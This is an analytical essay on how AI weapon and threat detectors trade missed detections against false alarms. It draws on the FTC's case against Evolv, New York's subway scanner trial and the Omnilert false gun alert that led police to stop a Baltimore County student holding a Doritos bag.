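*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026), which has not yet involved users, proposes that alert tools apply the cost rule and show analysts the resulting recommendation. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the tool should recommend investigating any alert with at least a 1/11, or 9%, chance of being real. On a standard network dataset, replacing a 50% threshold with this rule reduced one detection model's missed attacks from 23,693 to 2,286 and increased its false alarms from 12,959 to 20,396.

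The "analysts" in this test were fixed thresholds in a program, so the simulation shows how much the rule could save if people followed it exactly, but not whether they would. Screeners ignored correct alarms at a predictive value of 30%, which suggests that some analysts might resist a recommendation to investigate at 9%. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study with 40 people, including 15 practitioners, but leave it for future work.

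## Weapon detectors in schools and subways

An analyst who escalates a harmless alert wastes a few minutes. When a weapon detector at a school or station raises a false alarm, most of the consequences fall on the person it flags, who did not choose the detector and has no say in how much others trust it. In the experiments, the consequences of a mistake, if any, mostly fell on the participant who made it.

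### What Evolv promised schools

Evolv Technologies sells AI-based security scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, filed a complaint alleging that Evolv had misled its customers. More than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners, and school systems made up half of the company's business.

According to the FTC's complaint, Evolv claimed that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, work faster and more accurately than metal detectors, and cut labour costs by 70%. The first two claims amount to a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of zero. The FTC alleged that scanners in schools missed weapons and flagged laptops, binders and water bottles.

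In October 2022 the scanners at one school reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, and someone stabbed a student with it. Officials then raised the "sensitivity" setting (how readily the scanner raises an alarm, not d′), and the false-alarm rate reached 50%. The FTC's announcement doesn't define this rate. It may mean that the scanners flagged half of the people carrying nothing dangerous, in which case a school with 1,000 students would have to stop about 500 of them every morning. It is very unlikely to mean the share of alarms that were false, because half of all alarms would then have found a weapon.

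Evolv introduced another setting in 2023 to catch more knives. It warned that the scanners would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that schools might need more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts and divert harmless items by hand. According to the complaint, these steps made the system more like the cheaper metal detectors.

Under the proposed settlement, certain schools could cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, and Evolv could no longer misrepresent its scanners' accuracy, speed or labour costs. The terms the FTC announced don't require Evolv to publish a hit rate or a false-alarm rate, so a school that kept its scanners would still have to measure these itself. The settlement takes legal force only when a judge signs it, and the FTC's case page lists the case as pending.

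In its reply, reported in PYMNTS's *FTC: Evolv Oversold Abilities of AI-Powered Weapon Detector*, Evolv said it was pleased that the FTC had not challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology, and argued that the dispute was about marketing. That is a fair account of the legal case, but it doesn't help a school that relied on the marketing when planning its staffing.

### One subway trial, two error rates

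New York City tried Evolv's scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024. The police released the results two months after the trial ended, following several requests from a local politics magazine, City & State (2024). In 2,749 scans, the scanners found 12 knives and no guns, and raised 118 false alarms.

ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reported a false-positive rate of 4.29%, while an opinion piece from Roosevelt House, a policy institute at Hunter College, put it at 90%. Both figures come from the same 118 false alarms. If each knife set off one alarm, 118 of the 130 alarms were false.

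| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scans that ended in a false alarm | 118 / 2,749 | 4.3% |
| Alarms that were false | 118 / 130 | 91% |
| Alarms that found a gun | 0 / 130 | 0% |
| Weapons that the scanners caught | 12 / unknown | unknown |

A rider deciding whether to put up with the scanners might care most that 4.3% of scans, or about one in 23, lead to a needless stop. An officer who hears an alarm needs to know that 91% of alarms are false, so there is only a 9% chance that the rider has a weapon. Under the cost rule, the officer should search if missing a weapon is at least ten times as bad as searching someone for nothing. Most people would probably accept that ratio for a gun, though perhaps not for every knife.

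The hit rate is missing because the published figures do not show how many riders carried a weapon past the scanners. Finding no guns could mean that nobody had one or that the scanners missed them. If more than about one rider in 900 had carried a gun that the scanners could detect, a trial of this size would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one. This assumes that people with guns were as likely as anyone else to go through a scanner. The police did not report how many riders refused to be scanned.

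Mayor Eric Adams called the trial "very impressive" in late August, weeks before the police released any results, according to a newspaper report republished by ArcaMax. The Legal Aid Society, which had opposed the scanners on privacy grounds, called it "objectively a failure" in FOX 5 NY's *Here's how many weapons the NYC subway scanner pilot program found*. The results do little to support the mayor's view. The scanners caused many needless stops and found a few knives, but the results can't show how well the scanners detect guns.

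### A snack bag and a cancelled alert

Baltimore County's schools use a different kind of detector, software from the Virginia company Omnilert that looks for guns in images from thousands of ordinary security cameras. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been eating Doritos and was waiting outside Kenwood High School after football practice.

Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image first. A company spokesman told the local news outlet The Banner that the staff thought it closely resembled a gun and forwarded it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) includes a joint statement with the police that describes what happened next.

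| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

Allen said that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the empty bag. The television station WMAR reported that several officers then looked at the picture together and decided that it looked more like a bag than a weapon. Omnilert's spokesman thought that most people would still take it for a gun. The officers and the spokesman already knew that it was a bag, so their opinions are not a good guide to how the picture looked at 7:04.

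Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police, according to The Banner's account of a report by Maryland's Inspector General for Education. Only the safety staff were supposed to decide how to respond. The principal received the alert for information, as a text message with a link to a video, and paused the video to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation. The principal noticed the cancellation only after trying to reach the safety staff and speaking to the police.

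This looks like overtrust in the detector, but it may not have been. Suppose that one forwarded alert in 200 shows a real gun, and that reviewers quickly cancel 99% of the false ones and none of the real ones. The probability of a gun when an alert is still active some minutes later is

0.005 / (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01) ≈ 0.33

A principal who did not know the reviewers' verdict and believed that nobody had cancelled the alert after 13 minutes could therefore have good reason to call the police, even if she had a low opinion of the software.

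The arriving officers knew even less about how doubtful the alert was. The school system says they were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", a description that includes neither an error rate nor a cancelled alert. In laboratory studies, the person deciding usually sees the detector's result directly. Here, the officers received a report of a weapon, although the detector had flagged only a possible gun in a camera image.

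### When someone else pays for a false alarm

The cost rule gives a different answer depending on whose costs go into it. Suppose that calling the police costs the principal 1 unit of trouble, an armed stop costs an innocent student 20, and ignoring a real gun costs 1,000. If she counts only her own trouble, she should call whenever the chance of a gun is above

1 / (1 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1%

If she also counts what happens to the student, the threshold is

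(1 + 20) / (1 + 20 + 1,000) ≈ 2%

A new alert with a 0.5% chance of being real falls between the two thresholds. Someone who ignored the harm a false alarm does to the student would call the police at once, while someone who counted it would want a review first, provided the delay did little harm if the gun was real. The school system's rule that safety staff must validate an alert before anyone calls the police fits the higher threshold. The procedure failed because it did not stop a cancelled alert from reaching the police by another route.

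The week he was searched, Allen told The Banner that he was still comfortable going to school but would wait indoors after practice. A month later, his grandfather said that Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had stopped him.

In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) argued that the Evolv settlement protected children as well as the schools that bought the scanners. Students may benefit if their schools have better information when choosing detectors. But the right to cancel a contract belongs to the schools, not to the students whom the scanners stop.

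### How many of the alerts were false

Four students, including Allen, sued Omnilert, the school system, the county and several officials and police officers on 17 November 2026. Their complaint alleges that more than 99% of the alerts in the county's schools were false. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) compares this with the inspector general's figures. Omnilert's monitoring removed 96% of the objects the software first flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts sent on to the schools over two years required a call to the police.

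If both figures cover the same period, for every 10,000 objects that the software flagged, about 400 alerts reached the schools and fewer than four led to a necessary police call. The rest were not necessarily false alarms, since some showed replica guns and others showed objects that deserved a closer look. Whether a toy gun counts as a correct detection depends on whether the software's task is to find anything shaped like a gun or only guns that can fire.

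The same ambiguity affects the record of Charles County, another Maryland district that uses Omnilert. Its security director told The Banner that the district had had no false positives, but he also described sending principals pictures of students the system had flagged, and contacting the parents if the students had been playing with toy weapons. By the stricter definition, alerts for toy weapons would be false alarms too.

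The lawsuit also alleges that the software gave a 90% probability that Allen had a gun. If such scores were accurate, nine in ten alerts with that score would show a gun. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that fewer than one in 100 forwarded alerts led to a police call, unless very few alerts score that high. A school that sees these scores should compare them with its own records before treating them as predictive values.

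### Repairs and lawsuits

After the incident, the superintendent said the program had done what it was supposed to do, and Omnilert said its system had worked as designed. Their claims are reasonable if the software is meant to flag possible guns and people are meant to decide, because the reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes. But the wider system, which includes text messages, principals and police officers, did not work that evening.

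The inspector general found no sign of bias in the software, which he said analyzes objects, not race or gender. According to the report, "the perceived threat was based on the student's hand movement." Allen's grandfather still believed that racial bias played a part. He also questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which the finding about the software does not cover.

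His office recommended that the schools review how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. Officials told investigators that principals had received training before the system went live, but had no attendance records to prove it. The school system agreed to follow the recommendations and said it had retrained administrators and its police partners in November 2025. It also told administrators to take any concerns to senior school officials. These changes should make a cancelled alert less likely to lead to an armed response, but they do not reduce the number of false alerts the software raises.

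Charles County had already taken the simplest precaution by sending alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its security director said. This limits how many people can act on a cancelled alert, but also how many can step in if the security team misjudges a real one.

The students want damages and a court order that stops the schools and police from using Omnilert until they have adequate training and verification procedures. According to Eberhart (2026), in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*, the case will test how far a vendor is responsible for its detector's mistakes. If courts made vendors pay for some of the harm that now falls on students, vendors would take that harm into account when deciding when to raise an alarm.

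Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a miss. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a classmate. In a May 2026 complaint, a student injured in the attack alleges that Omnilert's system was running but failed to detect the handgun before the shooting, and that the company did not properly disclose how camera placement, lighting and distance limit the system. No court has established the allegations. A vendor that could be liable for both misses and false alarms can't protect itself simply by moving the detection cutoff.

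### Why continued use doesn't prove trust

The evidence on trust in these cases consists of remarks and decisions, not ratings taken before and after an error. Baltimore County's schools stood by their detector after the lawsuit, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026). But the schools were defending themselves in court and have a three-year, $2.6 million contract that ends in 2027, so even officials who privately doubted the detector would have had reasons to support it publicly.

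Evolv added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). Schools may buy scanners because they trust them, because parents demand action after a shooting, or because a grant covers the cost. The FTC noted that Evolv generally ties customers to multi-year contracts, so even a renewal may come long after a school has changed its mind. The number of eligible schools that used their right to cancel would be somewhat better evidence of trust, although a school might keep a scanner it distrusts for lack of a replacement.

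Repeated false alarms from one weapon detector evidently did not lead a Pennsylvania district to reject them all. WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026) reported in September that the district was adding OpenGate detectors to all five of its elementary schools, after two years of using them in its secondary schools. A federal grant covered the $121,000 cost. By November, the district's high school had switched off another detector, Wi-AI, which kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The high school had agreed to help train Wi-AI, so errors were expected, and staff may have found it easier to abandon than a finished product.

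Successful detections could also affect trust. KLIF's *Gun Found At McKinney High* (2026) reports that an Evolv scanner detected a gun at a Texas high school in November 2026 and that a student faced charges. Because a find like this makes the news and a missed gun may never be discovered, people who judge the scanners from the news will hear about an unrepresentative sample of their results.

To measure how an incident changes trust, researchers would need to survey students, parents and staff before and after it, and compare them with people at similar schools that had no incident. They would also need to ask about trust in the detector separately from trust in the people who respond to its alerts, because a student who saw what happened at Kenwood could think the software is fairly accurate and still fear how adults will respond to its next alert.
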